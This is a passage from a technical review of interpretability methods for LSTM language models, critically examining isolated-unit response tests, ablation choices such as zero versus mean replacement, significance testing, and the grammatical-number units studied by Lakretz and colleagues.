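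*Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) gives some evidence that decay follows a similar pattern inside a running network. Its language model has units with timescales assigned in advance. The effect of a single word on the cell states faded faster in units with shorter assigned timescales. The comparison is between groups of 100 units, so it gives little information about any single unit.

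The metric uses the settling time of the hidden state, which can be very different from that of the cell state. Suppose a unit has a forget gate of 0.9, input and output gates of 1, and a candidate that is 1 when the input is on and 0 when it is off. When the input switches on, the cell state climbs towards 10 and takes 22 steps to cover 90% of the distance. The hidden state, tanh(*c*), is already 0.96 after two steps. If the input then switches off, the cell state has to fall from 10 to about 0.1 before the hidden state drops to a tenth of its earlier value, which takes 44 steps. A test with only an upward step would rank this unit among the fastest, but adding a downward step would reveal that it retains a trace of the input for a long time.

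If the output moves only from 0.50 to 0.52, it is already within 10% of its final value before the jump, so a literal reading of the window's definition gives a settling time of zero. The formula is also only approximate for a real isolated unit, because the unit's own output feeds back into its gates and candidate.

### Results on four tasks

The most detailed results come from a 64-unit network trained on sequential MNIST. The network reads a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit one pixel at a time, row by row, and then classifies the digit. About 20 units settled quickly and 10 slowly. Half the units rose in response to the step ("excitatory") and half fell ("inhibitory"). Almost 90% responded to the sine wave at roughly its frequency, which Hasani and colleagues took as a sign of a linear transformation.

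Hasani and colleagues also checked the units' speeds in the running network. They displayed the hidden states of all 64 units, sorted by settling time in isolation, while the network read an image of a 6. The fast units reacted to pixel changes almost immediately and the slow ones somewhat later. This is good evidence that isolation preserves something about a unit's speed, because it compares the same units in both conditions. But it covers only one image, and they judged the match by eye. Measuring each unit's delay over many images and correlating it with the settling time would be a much stronger test.

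Next they trained networks with 128 units on four tasks: sequential MNIST, forecasting the S&P 500 stock index, forecasting the CO₂ concentration at Mauna Loa, and classifying the secondary structure of proteins (the local shape each part of the chain folds into). The averages over all units were as follows.

| Task | Settling time | Output change | Amplitude | Correlation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
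| Sequential MNIST | 6.96 ± 4.08 | −0.04 ± 0.58 | 0.73 ± 0.30 | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 9.83 ± 0.46 |
| S&P 500 | 5.62 ± 1.73 | 0.02 ± 0.16 | 0.31 ± 0.05 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 2.86 ± 2.19 |
| CO₂ | 5.65 ± 1.64 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.27 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 9.83 ± 0.08 |
| Proteins | 7.96 ± 6.65 | 0.08 ± 0.54 | 0.68 ± 0.22 | 2.07 ± 1.21 | 10.36 ± 1.65 |

The original caption describes the second number in each pair as a variance, although "±" usually introduces a standard deviation.

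Hasani and colleagues write that the protein network had the fastest dynamics, with the smallest settling times, but its mean settling time of 7.96 steps is the longest of the four. Both could be true if many of its units were very fast and a few extremely slow ones raised the mean. The large spread of 6.65 makes this possible, and a median would show whether it is right. The comparison between tasks is also hard to interpret, because one step is a pixel in one network and part of a protein in another.

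The correlation column has a similar problem. According to the text, both the output change and the correlation indicated that about 56% of the units in the protein network were inhibitory. But the column has a mean of 2.07 and a spread of 1.21, so at most about a quarter of its values can be negative, whatever the shape of the distribution. The column may contain absolute values, which would hide the direction of each unit's response.

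The settling times are surprisingly short. For fixed gates, mean settling times between 5.6 and 8.0 steps correspond to forget gates between about 0.66 and 0.75. With a forget gate of 0.72, a unit in the MNIST network would retain only about 0.01% of a stored value after 28 steps, when the network reaches the pixel directly below. Yet recognising a digit requires combining information from many rows. The network might rely on a few slow units or on loops between units, which are absent when units are tested in isolation. Or the units may retain values for longer than the settling times imply. The upward step measures the gates while the input is 1, but most of an image is background. If the background pixels are 0, a unit's memory between strokes depends on its forget gate at an input of 0.

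These averages may also reflect initialization more than the task. LSTM implementations commonly set the forget gate bias to 1 at initialization, which gives a gate value of σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and a settling time of about 7 or 8 steps before any training. Running the same test on untrained networks would show how much of the distribution comes from training.

### Whether the scores predict ablation damage

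The scores are more useful if they identify the units that matter to the network. To check whether they do, Hasani and colleagues removed each unit of the four 128-unit networks in turn and measured the change in the misclassification rate or, for the two forecasting tasks, the mean absolute error. They plotted these error changes with the units sorted by output change or amplitude.

In the CO₂ network, removing units with a higher amplitude tended to do more damage, as did removing units with a large output change in either direction. The paper reports the same pattern for MNIST and describes the loss of accuracy as dramatic, though the text gives no figure. In the stock network, most units had similar scores, and removing a few units with the highest amplitudes did more damage. In the protein network, the average damage was the same across the ranking.

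The plotted curves are moving averages over 23 units, or 18% of the network, with a shaded band for the standard deviation. This makes it hard to draw conclusions about single units. If removing one unit raised the error by 10 percentage points and removing its neighbours in the ranking had no effect, the curve would rise by only 0.43 points across 23 positions. The shaded band would widen, but it would not show which unit was responsible. For the stock network, Hasani and colleagues highlight the damage from removing units 120 to 128 in the amplitude ranking, a group much smaller than the averaging window. In the ranking by output change, they highlight units 1 to 40 and 100 to 128, which together make up more than half of the network.

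Averaging can also make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose the correlation between the score and the damage is 0.3 across individual units, so the score explains 9% of the variation. Averaging over 23 neighbours keeps the trend but divides the variance of independent noise by 23, which raises the correlation to about 0.83. The text reports no correlation coefficient between any metric and the damage, for single units or for the averages. One would have been easy to provide, and 128 units are enough to distinguish a correlation of about 0.17 from zero at the 5% level.

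The protein result is the least convincing of the four. Hasani and colleagues argue that the units' similar scores predicted equal contributions, and that the flat curve verified this. We would also expect a flat curve if the scores had no connection with the damage. The scores were also not especially similar. The spread of the output change was 0.54 in the protein network, compared with 0.12 in the CO₂ network, where Hasani and colleagues interpret differences in the same score as differences in importance.

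The paper describes the amplitudes of the MNIST and protein networks in the same terms, as gradually increasing with weak values, and concludes that the units within each network contribute about equally. Ablation then showed large differences between units in the MNIST network and none in the protein network, yet the paper treats both results as confirmation. A proper test would require specifying beforehand how much variation in the scores should produce a visible difference in damage.

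The CO₂ and MNIST results still suggest that testing a unit in isolation, which takes little compute, can give some information about the unit's importance in the network, at least on average over groups of units. The strength of this relationship is unknown.

Later versions don't appear to have changed the analysis much. Hasani and colleagues presented the paper at a neural network conference in Budapest in July 2019 with an almost identical abstract. One chapter of Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), is based on the conference paper and covers the same topics in the same order.

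The paper links to a public repository for the code of all its experiments. The repository's description, *Response charactrization for interpretation of the dynamics of long short term memory*, lists scripts that generate the data and plot the ablation results. But according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the repository is 1.95 KB, about enough for the description and a licence, and its last upload came within three minutes of its creation in September 2018. The scripts were probably never uploaded. If so, anyone who wants the missing correlation would have to train the networks again.

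### Amplitude and the number of units

Hasani and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes, from 32 to 320 units, on each task. The amplitude of the sine response was roughly inversely proportional to the number of units. They interpret this as a division of labour, in which each unit needs to contribute less to the prediction when there are more units.

The proportionality can't hold over the whole range for every task. The mean amplitude in the MNIST network was 0.73 with 128 units, so it would be four times as large, or 2.9, with 32 units. A hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, which limits the amplitude to 2. The same calculation for the protein network gives 2.7, so in both cases the curve must flatten for small networks.

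The decline could also have causes other than division of labour. Training programs often draw the initial weights from a range that narrows as the layer grows, commonly in proportion to 1/√*N*. Smaller input weights give a smaller response, so some decline would appear even without training. Under this rule, going from 32 to 320 units would reduce the amplitude by a factor of about 3, compared with 10 under 1/*N*. A unit in a larger layer also receives signals from more units. It may therefore depend less on its direct input, so its response in isolation could shrink even if its activity in the running network stayed the same. Recording the amplitudes inside the network would distinguish this last explanation from the others.

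Settling times, by contrast, stayed about the same as the networks grew, except in the protein network, where they fell quickly. Hasani and colleagues concluded that a network learns the time delays in its data regardless of its size. This is plausible, but a common starting value for the forget gates would also produce settling times that don't depend on *N*. The researchers found that the protein network was heavily overfitting and suggested that its individual units had specialised in memorising parts of the training data.

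### What isolation leaves out

None of the five metrics includes the readout weights. Suppose one unit has an amplitude of 0.9 and a readout weight of 0.05, while another has an amplitude of 0.2 and a readout weight of 2. The first moves the output score by 0.045 over a cycle and the second by 0.4, about nine times as much, even though the amplitude metric ranks the first unit higher. Multiplying the amplitude by the size of the readout weight would account for a unit's direct effect on the output, and would require no further experiments because the weights are already available.

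This omission is odd given the theory behind the method. Hasani and colleagues start from observability, which is whether someone who sees only a system's outputs can distinguish its internal states. They cite a theorem that gives conditions on the weights for a simple recurrent network without gates to be observable. One sufficient set of conditions is that the matrix of recurrent weights is invertible, every unit has a nonzero weight to the output, and the input weights are nonzero and differ in absolute value. They considered similar conditions too difficult to derive for an LSTM, so they used artificial signals instead. But testing a unit on its own removes the output weights and nearly all the recurrent weights, which the theorem relies on.

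Ranking units by their responses to artificial signals can also be misleading, since a unit may respond quite differently to real data. A pen stroke in an MNIST image may be only three pixels wide, so the input returns to background long before a slow unit has settled. If the gates are fixed, a unit with a forget gate of 0.9 completes 27% of its eventual change in three steps, compared with 88% for a unit with a forget gate of 0.5. Even if the slow unit's final change is twice as large, its cell state changes less during the stroke.

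The result of the sine test likewise depends on the chosen frequency. If the gates are fixed and the candidate follows a sine wave with height *a* and a period of *P* steps, the cell state oscillates with height

$$\frac{i\,a}{\sqrt{1-2f\cos(2\pi/P)+f^2}}$$

For very slow waves, this is 10*ia* with a forget gate of 0.9 and 2*ia* with a forget gate of 0.5. At a period of 10 steps, the two units are almost equal, at 1.7*ia* and 1.5*ia*. At a period of two steps, the unit with the forget gate of 0.5 responds more strongly. Matching the frequency to the training data, as Hasani and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but real data usually contain many frequencies at once.

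Connections between units can change the speed of a response as well as its size. For example, suppose two units have no recurrent weights to themselves, forget and input gates fixed at 0.5, and output gates fixed at 0.8. In isolation, each settles in 4 steps. Now suppose each unit's candidate also receives the other's hidden state with a weight of 1, and both units receive the same step. While the values are small enough for tanh to have little effect, each unit keeps half its old cell state and gains another 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of that value through the other unit. The pair therefore behaves like a single unit with a forget gate of 0.9 and takes 22 steps to settle, which can't be predicted from the units' isolated responses.

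In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) measured the speed of units without disconnecting them. They examined the 650 units in the second layer of the same language model in which Lakretz and colleagues found units for grammatical number. They ran the model on the second part of a long sentence from *Anna Karenina* twice, once after the sentence's real beginning and once after a random passage from elsewhere in the novel. Because the second part was identical both times, any difference in a unit's activation there came from the earlier context. They defined the unit's timescale as the number of words it took for this difference to fall by half.

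They repeated this with 77 sentences and 30 random passages. Of the 635 units they could measure, about 70% had a timescale below 3 words and about 13% had one above 7 words. (With fixed gates, a unit takes 3.3 times as long to settle by 90% as by half, so 7 words correspond to about 23 steps on the isolated test's scale.) The timescales were fairly stable across texts, with a correlation of 0.82 between the novel and Wikipedia.

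The units' timescales were much less stable across punctuation. In the main experiment, a comma and the word "and" separated the two parts of each sentence. When Chien and colleagues used pairs of sentences separated by a full stop instead, most units had a timescale near zero, as if the full stop had reset them. A unit's speed therefore depends on what the network is reading, because the input and the other units control the gates, so one test signal is not enough to determine it.

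Measuring a unit in the running network has a different weakness, because a unit with no lasting memory of its own can still have a long timescale if it receives input from a slow unit. The isolated test would classify such a unit as fast, so using both tests on the same units would help show where the network stores its information.

Chien and colleagues also examined the recurrent weights that isolation removes. They counted the unusually strong weights from each unit's hidden state to the layer's input and forget gates, and found that units with longer timescales tended to have more of them (a correlation of 0.31). Within this network of strong connections, they identified a densely connected group, which they called controller units. In a preliminary test, ablating the controller units reduced word-prediction accuracy throughout the sentence. Ablating another group of units with long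 timescales but more ordinary connections reduced it only for the last words. The link between timescale and strong connections may be specific to certain networks. Chien and colleagues did not find it in a smaller LSTM with 100 units per layer or in a GRU, although long timescales were similarly rare in both.

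## How a single unit is ablated and the effect measured

Neither a recording nor an isolated test shows whether the network's output depends on a unit, so researchers turn to ablation. The experiment goes as follows:

1. Choose a unit.
2. Choose the variable to overwrite, normally the hidden state *h* or the cell state *c*.
3. Choose the time steps at which to overwrite it.
4. Choose a replacement value, such as zero or the unit's average.
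5. Run the network on a set of test inputs with and without the replacement, and compare a measure of the output, such as accuracy.
6. Restore the unit and repeat the experiment for every other unit.

Because of the last step, ablation takes more computation than recording. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) reports 1,300 ablations for each of two tasks on an Italian language model with two layers of 650 units.

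Published descriptions of ablations can be very brief. Lakretz and colleagues (2019) fixed each unit's "activation to zero", and Hasani and colleagues "knocked out" units. Neither phrase makes clear whether the researchers changed *h* or *c*, and the choice can matter a great deal.

### Hidden state or cell state

Other units receive only a unit's hidden state *h*, so setting *h* to zero at every step removes all of the unit's influence on them. Deleting all the weights that lead out of the unit has the same effect. The unit's cell state keeps updating in both cases.

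Suppose the forget gate is 1 and the unit adds 0.5 to its cell state at each of ten steps, while a researcher holds *h* at zero. The cell state still reaches 5. If the ablation then stops and the output gate is open, the hidden state jumps to tanh 5 ≈ 0.9999. The ablation hid the memory from the other units but did not erase it. (In a real network the cell state might take a somewhat different course, because the gates also receive the altered hidden states.)

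Setting *c* to zero after every update erases the memory and, since tanh 0 = 0, also makes the hidden state zero. The two methods therefore have the same effect on the output if the ablation covers every time step, and differ only if it covers some of them. The unit from the four-step example illustrates the difference. It stores 0.9 at step 1, holds it with the output gate closed at steps 2 and 3, and opens the gate at step 4.

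| Ablation | c at step 4 | h at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Set h to zero at steps 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Set c to zero at step 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Set h to zero at step 4 | 0.9 | 0 |

Zeroing *h* at steps 2 and 3 changes nothing, because it was already zero. The unit is still storing a value that the network uses later, but a researcher who tried only this ablation would conclude that the unit does nothing in the middle of the sequence.

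Another ablation sets the old cell state to zero before the update, which leaves $c_t = i_t z_t$. The unit still responds to the current input but keeps nothing from earlier ones, so this tests its memory separately from its immediate response. The Sokoban experiment did this kind of ablation on a whole layer, replacing the carried-over cell state with its average.

Ablating a unit at different time steps can also separate its direct effects from its indirect ones. Zeroing *h* only at the step where the network makes its prediction removes the unit's direct contribution through the readout weights. Zeroing it at every step also removes the unit's earlier contributions through the recurrent weights. If the first ablation lowers a word's score by 0.5 and the second lowers it by 2, most of the unit's effect is indirect.

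### Removing a unit without retraining

In all these experiments, the remaining weights stay fixed, even though training adjusted them to work with the unit. By contrast, deleting a feature and training a new model on the rest shows whether the other features contain enough information for the task, but gives little evidence of what the original model used.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) trained small feed-forward networks to predict properties of words, such as their part of speech, from word vectors, which are lists of 50 numbers, or dimensions. They zeroed one dimension at a time in the trained networks and found that dimension 31 was by far the most important for almost every task. When they removed it and trained new networks, dimension 26 became dominant. After they removed both and trained again, the networks used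 most of the remaining dimensions.

With both numbers removed, accuracy hardly changed, going from 91.2% to 91.4% for parts of speech and from 95.4% to 95.9% for recognising names. The clearest loss was in predicting how common a word is, where the mean squared error rose from 0.349 to 0.413. This makes sense because both numbers were correlated with word frequency. Li and colleagues concluded that the original networks relied on word frequency because it was useful, but could get enough information from other numbers when these two were missing.

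Retraining also adds noise. Accuracy at classifying a word's sentiment fell from 85.7% to 81.8% when Li and colleagues removed only number 31, but was 86.0% when they removed both. The test set had 446 words, so the fall probably reflects chance differences between training runs. Ablation in a fixed network avoids this noise because both measurements use the same weights.

A related method leaves the network unchanged and trains a classifier on its recorded activations, excluding the units under study. Lakretz and colleagues did this to check whether other units also encoded grammatical number. Like the Sokoban probes, the classifier can pick up information that the network doesn't use, so its accuracy doesn't measure the damage from ablation.

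### An early formula for importance

Li and colleagues also gave an early general formula for the damage from ablation. For a test example *e*, let *S*(*e*) be the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, and let $S_{\neg d}(e)$ be the same quantity after setting *d* to zero. Here *d* can be one number in a word vector or one hidden unit. The importance of *d*, averaged over a set of examples *E*, is

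$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\frac{S(e)-S_{\neg d}(e)}{S(e)}$$

The printed formula seems to have the wrong sign. *S* gets larger as the prediction gets worse, so a harmful ablation gives a negative score, and no score can be higher than 1. But the paper treats negative scores as a sign that erasure helped, and its tables list scores as high as 104, for erasing the word "masterpiece" in a sentiment classifier. Swapping the two terms in the numerator fixes both problems.

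Dividing by *S*(*e*) can make the average depend mostly on examples where the model was almost certain to begin with. With the corrected sign, an ablation that lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 9.5, while one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 scores only 2.3. Averaging the increase in *S* without dividing avoids this problem.

Li and colleagues applied the formula to hidden units in their feed-forward networks and found that importance was spread more evenly in the higher layers. In their LSTMs, which classified the sentiment of sentences, they erased words instead of units.

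### Zero, mean and resampled values

Li and colleagues used zero as the replacement value, as did both studies by Lakretz and colleagues. Zero is simple but arbitrary. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for part of a network. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the problem precise for attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a transformer. The same reasoning applies to an LSTM unit, whose hidden state on an input *x* is the sum of two parts:

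$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

A unit's activation on input *x* can be written as *h*(*x*) = μ + δ(*x*), where μ is the unit's average activation over many inputs and δ(*x*) is its deviation from that average on *x*. Zero ablation replaces *h*(*x*) with 0, which removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces *h*(*x*) with μ, which removes only δ(*x*), the part that depends on the input.

Suppose a unit's hidden state is 0.8 on every input and its readout weight for some word is 3. The unit carries no information about the input, but it always adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the word's score. Zeroing the unit removes this 2.4, which makes the word about 11 times less likely relative to a word whose readout weight from the unit is zero. Mean ablation leaves the score unchanged because the unit's mean is already 0.8.

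Zero ablation can also mislead us about a unit that carries information. Suppose the unit's hidden state is 0.8 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one, its readout weight for the singular verb is 3, and half the sentences have singular subjects. The table gives the change in the singular verb's score under three replacements. Resampling replaces the unit's value with its value on another input, drawn at random.

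| Replacement | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.4 | 0 |
| Mean (0.4) | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| Resampled | 0 or −2.4 | 0 or +2.4 |

With zero ablation, the unit appears to matter only for singular subjects, because its value for plural subjects is already zero. The other two replacements affect both kinds of sentence. Whether a unit looks specialised for one class can therefore depend on the replacement value.

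A mean may be a value the unit never takes, like 0.4 in this example. Resampling avoids this, but the result depends on the draw. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws one replacement for each attention head and uses it in both conditions it compares, so the difference between them does not come from the draw. For an LSTM, it would make sense to copy the unit's whole sequence of values from another input, since drawing a new value at every step would replace a steady memory with noise.

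Researchers can also choose the other input deliberately. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces each neuron's activation with its value on a paired input. This could be the same sentence with a plural subject instead of a singular one, which would change the property of interest and little else. Optimal ablation instead replaces the activation with the constant that minimises the model's loss, so it measures the damage that even the least harmful constant causes.

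The choice of replacement value can change results considerably. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a ranking of attention heads by single ablation scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reversed the usual experiment by keeping only a small set of components and replacing everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros but in only 3% with resampled values. According to the paper, zeroing the other components also removes those that work against the prediction, which can raise the prediction's score above its level in the intact model.

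The choice of replacement value doesn't always affect the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* repeated its main analysis of one model with zero, mean and paired values. With all three, ablating neurons selected for one domain of tasks reduced performance in that domain more than ablating neurons selected for other domains.

### The 2025 comparison of zero and mean ablation

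Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They studied seven transformer language models on 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, ablated them together, and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

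The damage from zero ablation correlated almost perfectly with the damage from mean ablation in five models, with coefficients from 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2.

The high correlations in those five models are weak evidence that the choice between mean and zero doesn't matter. Their mean activations were around 0.0001 or less, so replacing a unit with the mean was practically the same as replacing it with zero. GPT-2 is a much better test because its mean activations are often far from zero. Its correlation was 0.541, so the damage from one method accounts for only 29% of the variance in the damage from the other.

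Mean ablation of randomly chosen units also lowered accuracy much more than zeroing them did. Averaged over the models, zeroing lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points for the selected units and 1.68 for random units, while mean ablation lowered it by 7.88 and 5.82. If the drop for random units stayed about the same in the five models with tiny means, it must have grown by roughly 14 points on average in the other two.

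This is surprising, because setting a unit to its own mean should usually disrupt the model less than setting it to zero. The way Kryvosheieva and colleagues computed the mean may explain the result. They describe it as an average "over the activations of all units in all layers", which suggests that every ablated unit in a model received the same value. For a unit that normally stays near 5, a shared value of 1 is hardly more neutral than zero. If this reading is right, they did not test the usual form of mean ablation, which sets each unit to its own average.

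Computing the mean of each LSTM unit's hidden state before choosing between zero ablation and mean ablation would show whether the choice is likely to matter. If a unit's mean is close to zero, the two methods are nearly the same. If it is far from zero, reporting both results would show how much of the damage comes from removing the unit's mean activation.

### Accuracy, relative probability and loss

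The measured effect also depends on how the researcher scores the output. In their Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues scored a sentence as correct if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Accuracy is the fraction of sentences the model gets right. They also computed what they called the success probability,

$$\frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{correct}}+p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

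which is 0.5 when the model has no preference. A third common measure is the loss, $-\ln p_{\text{correct}}$, which takes into account the probability the model gives to every other word. The table compares the three for a sentence where "is" is correct and "are" is wrong.

| Condition | p("is") | p("are") | Choice | Success probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.08 | 0.02 | Right | 0.80 | 2.53 |
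| Ablation A | 0.06 | 0.04 | Right | 0.60 | 2.81 |
| Ablation B | 0.04 | 0.01 | Right | 0.80 | 3.22 |
| Ablation C | 0.04 | 0.06 | Wrong | 0.40 | 3.22 |

Only ablation C changes accuracy. Ablation A clearly weakens the model's preference for the correct verb form, but not enough to reverse it. Ablation B makes both verb forms less likely without changing the preference between them, so only the loss changes. An increase in loss therefore doesn't show that a unit tracks grammatical number, because the unit could instead be helping the model predict that a verb is coming.

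Averaging the loss over ordinary text can hide the effect of ablating a specialised unit. If ablation raises the loss by 0.69 (halving the probability of the correct word) at one word in a thousand, the average loss rises by only 0.0007. The effect is much clearer on sentences constructed to require the unit's supposed function. Lakretz and colleagues built such sentences in 2019, with 600 in each condition. Ablating one of the two units they identified had no comparable effect on a mixed set of sentences.

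### Distinguishing an effect from noise

Almost every ablation changes the output a little, so researchers need a standard for what counts as an effect. In the 2019 study, the two units that stood out each lowered accuracy by more than 10% in several conditions. For the Italian network, Lakretz and colleagues used z-scores instead. They compared each unit's effect with the distribution of all 1,300 single-unit effects:

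$$z = \frac{\text{effect of the unit} - \text{mean effect}}{\text{standard deviation of the effects}}$$

and counted a unit as significant if its *z* was below −3. If the effects followed a normal distribution, the probability of such a value would be 0.00135 for each unit, so about 1,300 × 0.00135 ≈ 1.8 units would qualify by chance. The probability of at least one would be 83% if the units were independent. A cut-off of −4 would reduce it to about 4%.

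For sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun before the verb, two units had z-scores below the cut-off of −3, about as many as expected by chance. But their z-scores were −30.1 and −6.8, and under a normal distribution, the probability that any of 1,300 units reaches −6.8 is less than one in 100 million. The size of the z-scores is therefore much better evidence here than the number of units below the cut-off. These probabilities are only a rough guide, because ablation effects are often far from normally distributed, with very small effects for most units and large ones for a few.

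A z-score measures how unusual an effect is, and a very unusual effect can still be small. Ablating the unit with a *z* of −30.1 lowered accuracy only from 98% to 95%. Its z-score was extreme because ablating hardly any other unit had an effect. With the plural and singular nouns exchanged, ablating the same unit lowered accuracy from 94% to 75%, a much larger drop with a slightly less extreme *z* of −27.1.

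An extreme unit also increases the standard deviation used to judge all the others. In a set of 1,300 values, one with a *z* of −30.1 accounts for about 70% of the total variance. Leaving it out would reduce the standard deviation by 45%, so a unit with a *z* of −2 would move to about −3.7 and pass the cut-off. Using the median and a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect would avoid this masking.

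The z-score does not account for the choice of test sentences. The intact and ablated networks are tested on the same sentences, so only sentences where the answer changes affect the comparison. Suppose that, of 600 sentences, an ablation turns 18 right answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about √24/600, or 0.8 points. The effect is probably real, but a second set of 600 sentences could easily give a drop of 1 or 3 points.

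For each phenomenon, Kryvosheieva and colleagues chose units using 500 sentence pairs and measured the damage from ablation on the other 500, to keep chance effects from inflating the result.

They also ablated random sets of the same size. This comparison matters more as the sets grow. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under zero ablation.

| Share of units ablated | Selected units | Random units |
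|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

When the researchers ablated 0.5% of the network, the selected units did over five times as much damage as random ones, but at 5% they did only 1.2 times as much. Removing almost any 5% of the units would have caused most of the 15.17-point drop, which would look like the strongest result without the random sets for comparison. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. Ablating the selected 1% lowered accuracy by 20.91 points in Gemma and by 0.76 in DeepSeek.

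A permutation test provides a similar control for claims that units serve a particular kind of task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* shuffled the assignment of tasks to domains 10,000 times and checked how often a shuffled assignment produced as large a difference in damage as the real one.

### Top-k ablation

Ablating units one at a time can underestimate their joint importance, for example when several carry the same information. Testing every combination is impractical because 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs and about 365 million groups of three. Lakretz and colleagues therefore ranked the units by the damage each did alone, then ablated the top *k* together for each *k* from 1 to 10. This takes only nine more runs per task because the single-unit ablations already cover *k* = 1.

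The curve of accuracy against *k* shows how many units must be ablated to remove an ability. When accuracy is at chance, the remaining units no longer make the right answer more likely than the wrong one. Ablating more units can push accuracy below chance, which means the units that are left make the wrong answer more likely. An experiment that stopped once accuracy reached chance would miss this effect.

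Lakretz and colleagues applied the method to 20 Italian models that differed only in their random starting weights. Ablating a single unit never reduced accuracy on number agreement to chance. However, for sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb, ablating fewer than four units did so in every model.

The ranking can miss units whose functions overlap. If two units are perfect substitutes, ablating either one alone may do no damage, so both rank near the bottom and the top-*k* groups never include them. Re-ranking the remaining units after each ablation would find the second unit once the first was gone, but the first would have to be removed for some reason other than its rank.

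## Ablation studies of grammatical agreement

In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to match the singular "boy", although the plural "cars" comes directly before it. Linguists call a noun like "cars" an attractor, because people sometimes match the verb to it by mistake. In 2016 Tal Linzen and colleagues used such sentences to test language models. The model reads the sentence up to the verb and has to assign a higher probability to the right verb form than to the wrong one.

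The task suits ablation because we know what the network has to store. Between "boy" and "greets", it must retain whether the subject was singular or plural, even after processing a noun of the opposite number. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on such sentences, while matching the verb to the nearest noun would get nearly all of them wrong.

### Units 776 and 988

In 2019 Lakretz and colleagues applied the test to an English model that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia, but not specifically on agreement. They ablated its 1,300 units one at a time. Only ablating unit 776 or unit 988 repeatedly lowered accuracy to around chance when the subject and the attractor differed in number. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a dash where the ablation lowered it by less than 10%.

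| Example | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
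| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| Natural sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Ablating unit 776 seriously impaired agreement only when the subject was plural, and ablating unit 988 did so only when it was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues called them the plural unit and the singular unit. Both units also mattered when "openly and deliberately" came between the subject and the verb. That phrase contains no interfering noun, so the network seems to use the units for long gaps as well as for interfering nouns. When the verb followed the subject directly, or after one or two adverbs not joined by "and", no single ablation did much harm.

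"Around chance" is a loose description of some of these results. With 600 sentences per condition, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so 63.7% is clearly above chance and 39.9% clearly below it. Even at 48.0%, the network may not have been guessing on each sentence, because the sentences use only 15 verbs and the ablated network could have consistently chosen the plural form for about half of those verbs.

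Ablating unit 988 had no comparable effect on the natural sentences from Linzen's test set, perhaps because the network needs the unit for few of them. If 20% of them had a singular subject and a plural attractor, and the ablation lowered accuracy on these by 33 points, as it did on the constructed sentences, overall accuracy would drop by only 6.6 points. The experiment therefore shows that the network depends on unit 988 for sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor, but it doesn't show how much the unit contributes to ordinary text.

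### How a number unit stores the subject's number

Lakretz and colleagues worked out how a unit's gates would have to behave to carry a subject's number past an attractor, then compared this with recordings. In "the boy near the cars greets", an ideal singular unit would go through these steps:

1. At "boy", the candidate takes a value that depends on the noun's number.
2. The input gate opens, so the unit writes this value. (If the subject is plural, the gate stays closed.)
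3. The forget gate is close to 0 at the same step, which clears anything left over from earlier words.
4. During "near the cars", the forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, so the cell state stays the same and the attractor cannot overwrite it.
5. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the output gate opens and the stored value reaches the output layer.

The recordings of both units followed this pattern, except that the input gate was still partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculated that this helps with compound nouns such as "boy scouts", where the second noun determines the number.

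The partly open gate may also let the singular unit write to its cell state a second time, at the word after the subject. The unit's cell state was below −1 just before the verb, but a single write changes it by less than 1, so the unit must write at least twice if the forget gate really clears the memory at the subject.

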